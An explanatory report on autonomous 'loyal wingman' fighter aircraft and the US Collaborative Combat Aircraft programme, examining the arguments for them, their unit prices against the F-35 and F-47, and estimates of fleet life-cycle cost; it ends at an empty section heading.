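# Autonomous fighter aircraft: cost, numbers and consequences for air power

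## What autonomous fighters are and the argument for them

An autonomous fighter is a jet-powered combat aircraft that carries no pilot, flies mostly under software control and can enter enemy-defended airspace. It is also called an uncrewed fighter or loyal wingman. The American version is the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), the name of both a US Air Force programme and the aircraft the service buys under it. In 2023 an Air Force official described a notional plan for 1,000 CCAs, two for each of about 500 advanced crewed fighters.

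The idea of autonomous fighters grew out of a shortage of aircraft. According to *The Department of Defense's Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, the Air Force fleet was less than half its 1990 size by 2022, and its average fighter is about 30 years old. Each new generation of fighters has cost far more than the one before, so the Air Force has bought fewer replacements. It says it wants "affordable mass", meaning a large number of combat aircraft at moderate cost.

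### What a fighter does

Fighters are fast, agile jets that air forces use mainly to shoot down other aircraft. Most modern types also strike ground targets, jam radars and collect intelligence. In a dogfight, pilots manoeuvre for a shot within sight of each other. Beyond visual range, they rely on radar and other sensors and fire guided missiles from tens of kilometres away. This favours whoever detects the opponent first and still has missiles left.

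The purpose of autonomous fighters is air superiority, which the Congressional Research Service, in *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2025), defines as enough control of an airspace to operate there without prohibitive interference from enemy aircraft and missiles. A weaker side may settle for air denial, which means preventing the enemy from controlling the air without gaining control oneself. Planners measure effort in sorties, each of which is one combat mission flown by one aircraft, and losses by the attrition rate, the share of sorties in which the aircraft is lost.

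### How an uncrewed fighter differs from other drones

The MQ-9 Reaper, familiar from Iraq and Afghanistan, has a pilot who flies it from a ground station over a satellite link. It is a slow, propeller-driven aircraft for watching an area for hours and occasionally firing a missile, and it suits places where the enemy has few air defences. Brandon Tseng (2026), in *Betting on Autonomous Aircraft*, counts roughly 50 American losses of Predator drones, the Reaper's family, since 2023, many of them to cheap mobile weapons. Tseng co-founded Shield AI, which sells autonomy software and aircraft. An uncrewed fighter flies at jet speed, and its onboard software does much of what the Reaper's crew does by hand.

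An uncrewed fighter releases its weapons and returns to fly again, while a cruise missile, also a pilotless jet, destroys itself on its target. The boundary between them isn't sharp. Will Roper, who ran early programmes for uncrewed fighters at the Pentagon and then headed Air Force acquisition, said at a CSIS event, *The Past, Present, and Future of AI and Autonomy at the DOD* (2024), that he had wanted something closer to a reusable weapon than to an aeroplane. Aircraft in this middle ground are called attritable, meaning that they are reusable but cheap enough that a commander can accept losing them in combat.

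The small quadcopters used in Ukraine run on batteries and carry a few kilograms at most. Tseng puts the useful range of Ukraine's home-built tactical drones at about 30 kilometres. Most CCAs, by contrast, have a small business-jet engine with roughly 3,000 pounds of thrust and can carry air-to-air missiles.

"Autonomous" covers two layers of software. Flight autonomy keeps an aircraft flying safely along a commanded path. The RQ-4 Global Hawk, a reconnaissance drone that first flew in 1998, could already take off, land and follow waypoints by preprogrammed logic. Mission autonomy, which is newer and harder, chooses manoeuvres, positions and tactics to carry out a task that a person has set. *Autonomous Drones Will Not Replace Fighter Pilots, They Will Be Their Wingmen* (Moscioni, 2025) describes how DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, divides the work. A human may set the overall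 strategy, rank the targets and pick the weapon, while software handles the details of manoeuvre and engagement. The human may also be "on the loop", supervising a system that can act by itself and stepping in to stop it. The Air Force's buying office emphasised mission software in its briefing *Collaborative Combat Aircraft*, where one slide is titled "Autonomy Makes it a CCA".

### An illustrative mission

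The following mission is a rough composite of descriptions by the Air Force and by Anduril, a Californian defence company that builds a CCA called the Fury.

A pilot in an F-35, the main American stealth fighter, has to open a gap in a line of anti-aircraft missile launchers along a coast. Five CCAs fly far ahead. The pilot keeps the F-35's radar off because its signals would give away the jet's position. Two CCAs search the area and send back what they find over a datalink. A third jams the coastal radars. When enemy fighters climb to intercept, the pilot marks the targets and orders the remaining two CCAs to fire, and their software works out the approach, the spacing and the moment of release. Any missiles the enemy fires back will probably head for the nearest aircraft, which are the uncrewed CCAs. One CCA may then go on to attack the launchers, though it is unlikely to return, and the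 pilot decides whether to follow through the gap.

Brian Schimpf, Anduril's chief executive, told CBS News in *Anduril CEO unveils the Fury unmanned fighter jet* that uncrewed jets flying ahead of crewed fighters detect the enemy earlier, engage first and protect the pilots behind them. *Skyborg*, in the Air Force's *Airman Magazine*, adds that wingmen could take missile shots meant for a crewed jet. Roper thought they could also confuse the enemy, who would have to plan for the worst case if every radar blip might be a sensor carrier, a missile carrier or a real F-35. At the U.S. Air Force's *Senior Leaders hold Background Briefing on Collaborative Combat Aircraft* (2022), generals said that F-22 and F-35 pilots had directed simulated CCAs through an air-to-air interception, including missile shots.

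### From cheap test aircraft to the CCA programme

CSIS lists six research projects that led to CCA over about a decade. One of the earliest was the Air Force Research Laboratory's Low-Cost Attritable Aircraft Technology, which entered the budget in 2017 and aimed for an aircraft costing about $3 million. Roper's Strategic Capabilities Office ran a related project, Avatar, which he had called Skyborg until the public affairs staff objected. He revived the name at the Air Force for a programme that ran from 2019 to 2021 and concentrated on developing one body of software for many kinds of aircraft. The resulting autonomy core flew on four vehicles, and in 2022 the generals said they would use it directly in CCA. CSIS calculates that CCA would spend more in its first two years than the six earlier projects had spent in ten. The Air Force divides the programme into increments, each with its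 own requirements, competition and designs. In April 2024 it chose Anduril and General Atomics, the Reaper's manufacturer, to build test aircraft for Increment 1. General Atomics' YFQ-42A first flew on 27 August 2025 and Anduril's YFQ-44A, the Fury, on 31 October. Production contracts followed in 2026.

### The argument in premises

The case for these aircraft is scattered across speeches, interviews and budget papers. Put in order, it runs:

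1. Uncrewed fighters cost less than crewed ones.
2. Factories can build them faster.
3. Air forces can copy and improve software in ways they cannot copy and improve pilots.
4. Commanders can tolerate losing them.
5. Therefore large numbers and good software beat a few superb airframes.

Advocates expect autonomous fighters to cost less because an aircraft without a pilot needs no life support, cockpit displays, manual controls or ejection seat. Schimpf also attributes the lower cost to the choice of parts. The Fury has a mass-produced commercial engine, and he says any American machine shop could make its landing gear. Officials have estimated a unit cost (the price of buying one more aircraft) of about a third of a crewed fighter's. Because operators could train in simulators instead of flying the aircraft, advocates also expect savings in life-cycle cost, which adds development, operation,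 support and disposal for the whole fleet.

Advocates contrast the speed of autonomous fighter programs with the F-35, which takes two to three years to reach a customer after the order. Palmer Luckey, Anduril's founder, told the Hoover Institution (2026) that the Fury went from contract to first flight in 556 days. Anduril calls the Fury a clean-sheet design, but the Congressional Research Service notes that in 2023 Anduril bought a company that had already developed a large drone of that name. Roper focuses more on production than development. He wants the Pentagon to design the factory first and then the best aircraft that the factory can build in quantity. The Air Force would buy the aircraft from a running production line, much as it buys weapons.

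Unlike a pilot's skill, a program that flies one aircraft well can be copied into a thousand more. It can also be adapted to other types of aircraft. Tseng says that Shield AI needed three years to get its software flying an F-16 and 120 days for the Kratos Firejet, a small jet drone (the company's chief executive gave 180 days for the Firejet in 2024). He says about 90 percent of the work now carries over from one machine to another. To make use of this, the Air Force buys mission software separately from airframes and owns the standard that connects them, so that it can install a better program without buying a new aircraft. Roper wanted some CCAs to fly into danger just to collect data for retraining the algorithms.

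The premise about losses is partly financial and partly tactical. Roper argued that the American military needed "things we could lose", and that an aircraft cheaper than whatever it threatens puts the financial strain on the enemy. Luckey made the tactical argument in an interview that Defence Connect reported in *AI fighter jets a ‘complete revolution’ for future combat operations*. He said that a century of air combat has produced manoeuvres that would destroy the enemy but probably kill the pilot, and that instructors teach them only as things to avoid, but an aircraft with nobody on board could use them. Major General Scott Jobe, then head of plans and requirements at Air Combat Command, made a milder claim in the 2022 briefing, saying that CCAs let a commander take risks in places where nobody would want to put an American pilot.

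Low cost, fast production and tolerable losses are supposed to supply the numbers, and software the quality. But the argument also requires each aircraft to be good enough to matter. Roper treats this as a problem of finding the right price. If the aircraft costs too much, it is no longer expendable, and if it costs too little, the enemy can ignore it. The premises can therefore conflict, since every added sensor or bit of stealth improves the aircraft but makes its loss harder to accept. Not everyone in the business accepts that software matters more than the airframe. Tseng, whose company is known for its software, rejects that reading of its strategy and says the lasting advantage lies in good software and good aircraft together.

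### Replacing crewed fighters or multiplying them

Advocates draw two conclusions from this argument. The weak claim is that uncrewed fighters make crewed ones more effective by giving their pilots more sensors and missiles to command. The strong claim is that uncrewed fighters replace crewed ones altogether.

The two claims also need different evidence. The weak claim requires only that spending a given sum on CCAs adds more fighting power than spending it on more crewed jets, with a pilot nearby to handle what the software can't. The strong claim requires uncrewed aircraft that can carry out a whole mission, including dealing with surprises, without support from a crewed jet.

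Elon Musk is the best-known proponent of the strong claim that crewed fighters are obsolete. "The fighter jet era has passed," he told an Air Force audience in February 2020 (*Elon Musk*, Air & Space Forces Magazine). *Elon Musk says military drones will outlive fighter jets* (Fox Business, 2020) reports that he proposed a competitor to the F-35 that would be a drone fighter under a human's remote control, with autonomy assisting its manoeuvres. Such an aircraft depends on a radio link that the enemy cannot cut. In November 2024 he made the case again with a video of drone swarms in formation, calling crewed fighters "obsolete in the age of drones" (Ma, 2024, *Elon Musk fires more shots at manned fighter jets*). The Pentagon's F-35 office replied that pilots keep naming the F-35 as the fighter they want to take to war. Stacie Pettyjohn, a defence analyst at the Center for a New American Security,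 said that most of the drones the Pentagon was buying to increase numbers were not nearly as capable as crewed aircraft (Pickrell, Epstein and Jankowicz, 2024, *Elon Musk Says Human-Piloted Fighter Jets like the F-35 Are Obsolete*).

Among the manufacturers, Tseng of Shield AI holds the view closest to Musk's. The company's planned X-BAT has an engine in the same class as the F-16's, with around 29,000 pounds of thrust, and Tseng says it will do the missions of fighters and bombers without a crewed aircraft nearby. He also calls it a bet, and he doesn't say that air forces should stop buying crewed aircraft.

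Anduril's leaders mostly make the weak claim, though in revolutionary language. Luckey talks of a "complete revolution", but the formation he describes is an F-35 with five Furies. The Air Force told Congress in 2025 that CCAs would enhance crewed aircraft, not replace them. Roper has held much the same position since his time in office, when he told the journalist Harry Lye that Skyborg would free pilots for higher-level thinking and battle management. He dislikes the image of a wingman at the pilot's side, because he thinks a cheap aircraft should fly out in front, where the danger is. In 2024 he still expected human pilots "for the foreseeable future", because he thought AI would be easy to fool.

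Moscioni, a Navy EA-18G pilot turned researcher at Harvard's Belfer Center, makes the fullest case against replacing crewed fighters, citing a record of failed forecasts. In 2009, when the Air Force was training more drone operators than fighter and bomber pilots, there was talk that the fighter pilot's era was ending. In 2015 Navy Secretary Ray Mabus said the F-35 would almost certainly be the last crewed strike fighter his department bought. Ten years later the Air Force announced the crewed F-47, and photographs of China's newest combat jets appear to show cockpits as well. These choices show only what air forces believe, but Moscioni also cites test flights in which AI did "unexpected things" and the difficulty of getting pilots to trust it. He recommends keeping crewed combat aircraft through the end of the century.

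An air force can keep its pilots and still change how it fights. Heather Penney, a senior fellow at the Mitchell Institute, an air-power think tank, opened its 2024 panel *CCAs as a Disruptive Force* by warning against buying a hundred CCAs and using them as "slightly cheaper, more disposable F-35s". She argued that new weapons are most effective when their owners use them in ways the enemy does not expect.

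## What an uncrewed fighter costs to buy

The premise that uncrewed fighters cost less than crewed ones goes against a century of rising fighter prices. In 1979 Norman Augustine, a Pentagon official, compared the unit cost of each new generation of American fighter since 1910 and found that it had risen roughly tenfold every 20 years, or about 12 percent a year. He extended the line and joked that by 2054 the whole defence budget would buy one aircraft. The trend became known as Augustine's law.

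*The Economist* repeated the exercise in 2010 and found the same growth, and CSIS's *Updating Augustine's Law* extended the data to 2024. The F-35 cost $140 million on average when it entered service in 2016. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, expected the next crewed fighter, since named the F-47, to cost $300 million. Orders shrank as prices rose. The Pentagon planned to buy 86 fighters in fiscal 2025, 72 percent fewer than in 1985. CSIS placed a CCA on the same chart at Kendall's estimate of $25 million to $30 million, about a tenth of the F-47's expected price.

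Augustine's law is a loose trend. Extrapolated from the F-35, it would give a price of about $700 million for a fighter entering service in 2030, well above even Kendall's figure of $300 million.

CSIS attaches two caveats to its chart. The prices are in nominal dollars, so part of the rise is ordinary inflation. At 3 percent inflation, a tenfold rise over 20 years is still about five and a half times in real terms, and CSIS thinks adjusting for inflation would not change the picture much. The chart also leaves out support, which this report covers under life-cycle cost, and development, which adds a lot to the cost of each aircraft in a small fleet. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Wants Nearly $1 Billion to Start Buying CCAs in 2027*, the service had spent almost $1.91 billion on developing CCAs since fiscal 2024 and wanted another $1.37 billion for 2027. Spread over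 the first 150 aircraft, the total is about $22 million each, nearly as much as the aircraft itself. Over 500 aircraft it falls to about $6.6 million. Some of the money pays for later designs, so these figures overstate the development cost of the first batch.

Complexity alone can't explain Augustine's law. CSIS cites a 2009 DARPA study which found that cars and computer chips had improved enormously with practically no growth in cost. The other causes CSIS lists include mergers among defence companies, the Pentagon's process for setting requirements, and cost-plus contracts, which repay a company's expenses and add a fee. These have nothing to do with the pilot, so if the Air Force bought uncrewed fighters in the old way, their price could start lower but rise just as fast.

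### Where the saving comes from

Removing the pilot brings two less obvious savings beyond the cockpit equipment, according to *Trouble on the Horizon* (2024), a report from the Washington budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. A crewed jet carries costly backup systems for the pilot's safety, and the space the pilot needs makes the aircraft bigger and heavier. The extra weight requires more thrust and fuel, which add further weight.

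The rest of the saving comes from lower requirements for the aircraft and cheaper manufacturing. A CCA has a small commercial engine, fewer sensors and less stealth than an F-35. It can also have a shorter design life, because it can sit in storage while its operators practise in simulators. A crewed fighter is built to last thousands of flying hours, most of which go on training. Air Force Research Laboratory's *XQ-58A VALKYRIE* describes an effort to cut build time and cost with better design tools and commercial production methods. These could make crewed aircraft cheaper too.

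Kendall suggested thinking of CCAs as remotely controlled versions of the targeting pods, jamming pods and weapons that crewed jets carry under their wings, which means a CCA would replace only part of a fighter's load. The Air Force's choice of a first mission fits this description. Major General Joseph Kunkel, who ran the service's force design, said that planners had looked at jamming, reconnaissance and attacks on air defences before settling on "a missile truck", because stealthy crewed fighters carry few missiles internally. A missile truck can leave much of the searching to an F-35's radar, which saves money for an air force that already owns F-35s. This supports the weak claim, that CCAs make crewed fighters more effective. It does little to support the strong claim, because an aircraft that replaced the F-35 would need its own sensors.

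No public estimate shows how much of the saving comes from removing the pilot and how much from lower performance, but two cases suggest that removing the pilot saves less. The Global Hawk has no pilot, yet each one cost more than $100 million because it is large and carries expensive sensors. When Kendall wanted to cut the price of the next crewed fighter from $300 million to roughly that of an F-35, he talked about a simpler and smaller engine. He left open the possibility of an uncrewed version but was "reasonably confident" that the aircraft would have a crew. If the cockpit had been the main expense, he would have had a strong reason to start by removing it.

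The two kinds of saving overlap, because removing the pilot makes some of the cheaper standards acceptable. An air force will more readily accept a single flight computer or a higher chance of engine failure when nobody is on board, and an aircraft without a cockpit can be small enough to use a business-jet engine.

### The price per pound

"You buy aircraft by the pound," said Robert Winkler of Kratos, an American maker of jet drones, at a conference in September 2024. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA Drones Could Cost Less Than $1,200 per Pound*, he said crewed fighters and reconnaissance aircraft normally cost $4,000 to $6,000 a pound. The baseline for collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) and similar types was down to $1,200, and some companies were promising $600 to $800. On these figures, an uncrewed fighter is cheaper both because it weighs less and because it costs less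 per pound.

These figures are hard to reconcile with published prices. An F-35A weighs about 29,000 pounds empty, so at $101 million, a recent average with the engine, it costs about $3,500 a pound, less than Winkler's range for crewed aircraft. At $1,200 a pound, $27 million would buy 22,500 pounds of aircraft, more than three-quarters of the empty weight of an F-35A. A jet with 3,000 pounds of thrust must be far lighter than that. Either the Air Force is paying far less than $27 million for a CCA, or much of the price is for something other than the airframe.

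Winkler expected mission equipment to be the major cost of a CCA and said that its makers did not yet have sensors cheap enough to match the airframe. The Air Force has some of the best radars and cameras in the world, but he saw nothing "in the middle", meaning a very good, reusable sensor cheap enough for a CCA.

Weight is a poor guide to the cost of sensors, because a radar weighing a few hundred pounds can add several million dollars to the price. A figure of $1,200 a pound is therefore most useful for comparing bare aircraft, and less useful with each sensor the customer adds. An aircraft without sensors depends on others to find its targets.

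### From $3 million to "less than $30 million"

The best-known product of the Low-Cost Attritable Aircraft work, which had a price goal of $3 million, was the Kratos Valkyrie, a small stealthy jet that first flew in 2019. Kratos hoped to sell it for about $2 million, roughly the price of many missiles. In TWZ's *XQ-58 Valkyrie Drone Family Has Grown To Five Variants*, the company's chief executive, Eric DeMarco, said that figure was achievable when Kratos calculated it in 2015 and 2016, but that the design had since changed and costs had risen almost everywhere.

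By November 2026 the Valkyrie's price had reached $6 million to $8 million (Trevithick 2026, *MQ-58 Valkyrie Drones Now Cost $6M-$8M Each*). That figure depends on the configuration and excludes some mission systems (Καραϊωσηφίδης 2026, *Kratos Valkyrie*). General inflation since 2016 would have raised a $2 million price to only about $2.8 million.

The Valkyrie can also be used to check the price per pound. The prototype weighs about 2,500 pounds empty, so at $1,200 a pound it would cost $3 million, which was the old goal. At the new price it costs $2,400 to $3,200 a pound, close to the figure for an F-35A. The production version is probably heavier, which would lower its price per pound somewhat.

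The Air Force judged the Valkyrie too small for CCA. In 2023 it aimed for an aircraft costing between a quarter and a half as much as an F-35, and later narrowed the range to between a quarter and a third. Kendall put the price at $25 million to $30 million according to CSIS, about $27 million according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, and around $25 million per airframe according to Shephard Media's *Focus on economy over capability highlights the cost imperative for CCA success*. Others hoped for a much lower price. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Revisiting Production Goals for CCA with Eye Toward ‘Scale’* reports estimates from $5 million to $30 million, and the Navy set a limit of $15 million for its version.

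In March 2026 Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who runs the Air Force's fighter purchases, said that the programme had met Kendall's goal of buying each aircraft for a third of the price of an F-35. "We are doing much better than that," he added, without giving a number, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Officials Say They’re Beating Cost Goal for CCA Drones*.

The budget request that followed in April asked for $996.5 million to buy CCAs in fiscal 2027 but did not give a quantity. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force wants almost $1B to buy first CCA drones in 2027* (2026), Travis Sharp of the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington think tank, estimated about 30 aircraft. At $30 million each the money would cover 33, but Sharp rounded down because the first aircraft off a production line usually cost more than later ones. Air & Space Forces Magazine estimated around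 40 if the price had dropped below $25 million. It also warned that the request includes initial spare parts, so dividing the total by a published quantity would give only a rough price per aircraft.

The Air Force awarded production contracts in June 2026, but Helfrich declined to say how many aircraft each of the first three lots would contain or what each aircraft would cost, according to Defense One's *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen* (2026). The costs are classified "for now", according to Aviation Week's *USAF Awards CCA Production Contracts To Anduril, General Atomics* (2026). The closest figure to a price comes from Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*, which translates the one-third goal into "roughly less than $30 million" per aircraft.

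Shephard Media's *June drone digest* (2026) values the contracts at $4.5 billion for 150 aircraft, but it calculated that figure from Kendall's target, so it is not independent evidence of the price. In September 2026 the Air Force raised its goal to at least 500 CCAs in service by 2032. DefenseScoop's *Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032* (2026) still gives only the old price goal of about $30 million per aircraft and officials' assurance that they were beating it.

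That assurance is somewhat credible. The Air Force asked all five original bidders for new offers before awarding the contracts, and cost was one of its selection criteria. Officials also know that budget documents will eventually show quantities and spending, from which anyone can calculate the unit price. For now, though, the evidence for a price below $30 million consists of statements by the people running the programme.

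### Beside the F-35 and the F-47

Reports also give different prices for the F-35. Breaking Defense's *Air Force picks General Atomics, Anduril to build first CCA drone wingmen* (2026) uses about $82.5 million for an F-35A from the seventeenth production lot, without saying whether that includes the engine. Other reports use an average of about $101 million across recent lots, including the engine.

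| Aircraft | Price of one | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-35A, Lot 17 | about $82.5 million | Engine: not stated | Breaking Defense |
| F-35, recent lots | about $101 million | Average, with engine | Air & Space Forces Magazine |
| Next crewed fighter, now the F-47 | up to $300 million | Kendall's early estimate; engine: not stated | Taxpayers for Common Sense |
| CCA, Increment 1 | less than about $30 million | Goal that officials say they are beating; manufacturer supplies the engine | Air & Space Forces Magazine |
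| Navy CCA | $15 million at most | Target | Taxpayers for Common Sense |
| Kratos Valkyrie | $6–8 million | Excludes some mission systems | Καραϊωσηφίδης |

A goal of "a third of an F-35" means $27.5 million if the F-35 is priced at $82.5 million, and nearly $34 million if it is priced at $101 million. The goal also rises with the price of the F-35, so the programme could keep meeting it even as CCAs became more expensive.

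The F-47 is an even less certain basis for comparison, because the Air Force has not published a unit price. Defense Daily's *USAF Requests $5 Billion for F-47 In FY ’27, $1.5 Billion Increase* reports the service's funding request for the whole programme for one year, not the price of one aircraft. CSIS's comparison, in which a CCA costs a tenth as much as the new crewed fighter, depends on Kendall's $300 million. Kendall later said he would like the fighter to cost less than an F-35, or close to it. At that price, the ratio would be closer to three or four than to ten.

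The CCA price may also leave out things that an F-35 buyer gets with the aircraft. The Air Force buys the mission software separately. *USAF Orders Both General Atomics’ FQ-42 And Anduril’s FQ-44 Into Production* (Trevithick, 2026) explains that it pays for the software by licence, and that a company receives the full fee only if the software proves useful to the people flying with it. Another separate programme is developing the portable ground-control system. Officials have not said how much of this the one-third goal covers. An extra few million dollars per aircraft would be a much larger share of the price of a $20 million CCA than of an F-35.

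Even so, an F-35 costs far more to buy than a CCA on any of these figures. The $996.5 million requested for 2027 would buy about ten F-35s with their engines, or 33 CCAs at the full $30 million. If each CCA also had a hidden software cost of $5 million, the same money would buy 28. The first premise therefore holds for the price of one aircraft, but that comparison does not show that one CCA can do the work of one F-35.

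### The SpaceX comparison

CSIS argues that the Air Force hopes to repeat in fighters what the government's partnership with SpaceX achieved in rockets. A NASA review in 2011 found that SpaceX had spent about $400 million developing the Falcon 9 and its small predecessor, the Falcon 1. NASA then entered the Falcon 9's characteristics into the model that it and the Air Force use to forecast the cost of space systems. The model predicted a cost of $3.98 billion for a conventional NASA programme and $1.7 billion for a more commercial approach. The first figure is about ten times what SpaceX had spent on both rockets, and the second is more than four times. CSIS concludes that official cost models had not allowed for savings this large until a company achieved them.

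This is good evidence that government forecasts can be far too high, but it concerns development, while Augustine's law is about the price of each aircraft. The Air Force's $1.91 billion for CCA development since fiscal 2024 is already nearly five times what SpaceX spent developing the Falcon 9, not counting the 2027 request. The comparison is rough, because the Air Force was paying for two aircraft designs, their software and some early work on later increments, and because a dollar bought more in 2010. But the Air Force figure also excludes whatever the companies invested themselves.

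SpaceX's product was also easier to specify than a fighter, because a rocket's required payload and orbit don't change when an opponent builds a better radar. And it could sell launches to commercial satellite operators, whereas only governments buy combat aircraft.

The analogy fits best for competition from new companies willing to risk their own money. Anduril says that no new company had won an American fighter programme since the 1970s. Northrop Grumman paid for its own candidate for the first increment and lost. Both suggest that the market has opened up, and competition can hold prices down. Any proof that it has done so here is in the classified contracts.

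### Whether the price will rise again

CSIS also treats its chart as a warning, because the expected price of a "low-cost" uncrewed fighter rose from $3 million to as much as $30 million in eight years. Under Augustine's law, crewed fighters take 20 years to rise that much in price. The two figures are for different aircraft. Inflation, redesign and more expensive parts have raised the Valkyrie's own price three- or fourfold since 2016. The rest of the increase, a factor of about three, came from the Air Force's decision that it needed a larger and more capable aircraft.

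Each added requirement can be sensible. More range lets the aircraft fly from safer bases, and better sensors let it find its own targets. But requirements can accumulate, as they did on the F-35. Taxpayers for Common Sense blames many of that programme's troubles on trying to serve three services and a wide variety of missions with one design, which in practice became three aircraft. The programme's managers also started production before the design was stable, so each late change meant altering jets that had already left the factory.

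The managers of Increment 1 guarded against this by narrowing the requirement to one mission, air superiority, and setting a cost limit early. General Dale White, who oversees the programme, said in March 2026 that they had stayed "well within that". Dividing the programme into increments also means that new ideas can be saved for a later increment instead of being added to the aircraft already in production.

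The Air Force originally planned Increment 2 as a stealthy, high-end aircraft that would cost more than Increment 1. It reconsidered after wargames showed that large numbers of simpler CCAs would be more valuable in a Pacific war, and by 2025 it was publicly leaning towards cheaper aircraft whose loss it could more easily accept. Nine companies are now working on concepts, and Helfrich says that some would cost less than Increment 1 and others more.

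But as CCAs become more capable, there is pressure to accept a higher price. White said that the more CCAs could do "in lieu of a manned platform", the more it changed how the Air Force viewed their cost. In September 2026 Troy Meink, Kendall's successor as Air Force Secretary, said that the 500 aircraft planned for 2032 would perform many of the missions that crewed fighters perform today. A CCA that took over an F-35's work for $50 million would still be a bargain by that standard, but a commander would hesitate to lose it.

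Helfrich has said that his office is asking the nine companies, among other things, whether the aircraft must operate without a runway and whether it must fly 2,000 miles. Longer range generally requires more fuel and a larger airframe, and operating without a runway requires special launch and recovery equipment or an engine powerful enough to lift the aircraft vertically.

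## What a fleet costs over its life

A fighter usually costs less to buy than to operate and maintain. The United States plans to own about 2,500 F-35s, which would cost roughly $250 billion at the recent average price of $101 million each. GAO, the audit office of Congress, estimates that sustaining the American fleet over its lifetime will cost $1.6 trillion. That estimate covers decades and probably includes future inflation, which exaggerates the gap, but sustainment would still cost much more than purchase without it.

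Operating and support costs cover repair parts, maintenance, contract services and personnel. They are hard to forecast even for equipment the Pentagon already operates. According to GAO's *DOD Identified Critical Cost Growth* (2026), the Pentagon reviewed 36 weapon systems for fiscal 2023 and 2024 and found "critical" growth in these costs in 14 of them. One test for critical growth is a rise of at least 25 percent in the estimated operating and support cost over the rest of the system's life.

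The CCA has no service record on which to base a forecast of its lifetime cost. The most detailed public estimate is in *Ready Player None* (Sharp, 2025), a study for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA).

### The survey and the six scenarios

Sharp knew of no official figure for CCA operating costs, and industry experts told him they had also struggled to get one. So in January 2025 CSBA gave a confidential questionnaire to 38 people from the Pentagon, industry and think tanks. Sharp used the answers to two of its six questions in his cost model. One was how long aircraft like the CCA would serve. Most people chose either six to ten years or 11 to 20, and Sharp used ten. The other was how the total cost would divide between acquisition (development and purchase) and support. Most answers were between 60:40 and 33:67, and the most common was 60:40, which is typical of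 fixed-wing aircraft. Sharp used 40:60 for his more pessimistic case because he thought it fitted the spread of answers better than 33:67.

*CCA Sticker Shock* (Sharp, 2025) assumes a fleet of 1,000 aircraft and possible unit costs of $9 million, $23 million and $37 million. Combining each unit cost with each of the two splits gives six scenarios, which run from fiscal 2024 to 2045 in 2024 dollars. Depending on the split, a fleet of the cheapest aircraft costs $35 billion to $55 billion over its life, and a fleet of the most expensive costs $80 billion to $125 billion. The highest figure is about 9 percent of the life-cycle cost of the F-35 across all the American services.

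The opinions of 38 people are weak evidence for a cost estimate this large. Sharp takes their disagreement as a sign that even insiders don't know what will happen. He assumes that every aircraft serves its full ten years, with no training crashes or combat losses. The scenarios are more useful for identifying what drives the total cost than for predicting it.

### The arithmetic

Sharp's results fit a short formula:

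L = (R + nP) / a

A fleet's life-cycle cost is L = (R + nP)/a, where R is the development cost, n is the number of aircraft, P is the unit cost and a is the share of the life-cycle cost that goes on acquisition, meaning development and purchase together. If acquisition is 60 percent of the total, the life-cycle cost is R + nP divided by 0.6.

Sharp's published figures imply a development cost of between $11 billion and $13 billion, though he doesn't state a total. In his cheapest scenario, acquisition is 60 percent of $35 billion, or $21 billion. A thousand aircraft at $9 million each account for $9 billion of that, which leaves $12 billion for development.

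The budget plans Sharp used give about the same figure. The Air Force requested $392 million for CCA development in fiscal 2024 and $557 million in 2025, and planned $1.7 billion for 2027 and $3.1 billion for 2029. Sharp assumed that spending would then fall back to its 2024 level by 2032. He describes the 2027 figure as triple that of 2026, which puts 2026 near $570 million. If 2028 is halfway between 2027 and 2029, and spending falls steadily after that, the total for 2024 to 2032 is about $12.6 billion, or a little less in 2024 dollars. Actual budgets have so far been close to this projection. The Air Force's spending since fiscal 2024 and its request for 2027 total $3.28 billion, compared with about $3.2 billion in Sharp's projection for the same four years.

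With R at $12 billion, the formula gives these totals for 1,000 aircraft:

| Unit cost | Development and purchase | Total at 60:40 | Total at 40:60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $9 million | $21 billion | $35 billion | $53 billion |
| $23 million | $35 billion | $58 billion | $88 billion |
| $37 million | $49 billion | $82 billion | $123 billion |

The price in the bottom row is about four times the price in the top row, but the total is only 2.3 times as large, because development costs the same whatever the price of the aircraft. Cutting the price from $37 million to $9 million therefore saves 57 percent of the life-cycle cost. Even if the aircraft were free, the formula would give a total of $20 billion to $30 billion.

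The split between acquisition and support costs matters about as much as the purchase price of each aircraft. A fleet of $23 million aircraft that are expensive to support costs $88 billion over its life, more than the $82 billion for a fleet of $37 million aircraft that are cheap to support. An air force that chose between two designs on purchase price alone could easily pick the one that costs more overall.

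The Air Force's current goal is at least 500 CCAs by 2032 at no more than about $30 million each. By the same formula, 500 aircraft at that price would cost $45 billion to $68 billion over their lives, or $90 million to $135 million each. In a fleet of 1,000, each would cost $70 million to $105 million, because the development cost would be spread over twice as many aircraft.

### What the split implies for each aircraft

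A fixed split is a crude way to estimate support costs because it scales them with all acquisition spending, including development, which does not itself need maintaining. For the $9 million aircraft, development is $12 billion of the $21 billion acquisition cost, so it accounts for more than half of the estimated support bill. The typical 60:40 split also comes from aircraft that mostly serve for decades. Applying it to a ten-year life assumes the same proportion of support spending over far fewer years.

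Divided among 1,000 aircraft over ten years, the support bill comes to $1.4 million a year for each CCA in the cheapest scenario and $7.4 million in the most expensive. The Congressional Budget Office's *Availability, Use, and Operating and Support Costs of F-35 Fighter Aircraft* (2025) puts operating and support costs for all American F-35s at more than $5 billion in 2023. That is more than $6 million for each of the roughly 800 now in service, and the actual figure per aircraft was higher because the fleet was smaller then. In Sharp's most expensive scenario, an aircraft with no pilot therefore costs about as much to support as an F-35. That looks too high, unless the Air Force ends up flying CCAs as often as ordinary fighters.

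A better estimate would start from the yearly cost of supporting one aircraft. If that cost is s and the service life is T years, the total becomes R + n(P + Ts). Suppose, for illustration, that T is ten years and s is $2 million regardless of the purchase price. Then 1,000 aircraft cost $41 billion at a unit price of $9 million and $69 billion at $37 million, so the fourfold price cut saves only about 40 percent. Each additional $1 million of yearly support per aircraft adds $10 billion, which is more than the purchase cost of the fleet at the lower price. A cheap airframe that needs frequent repairs could cost more over its life than a sturdier one.

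### Aircraft that stay on the ground
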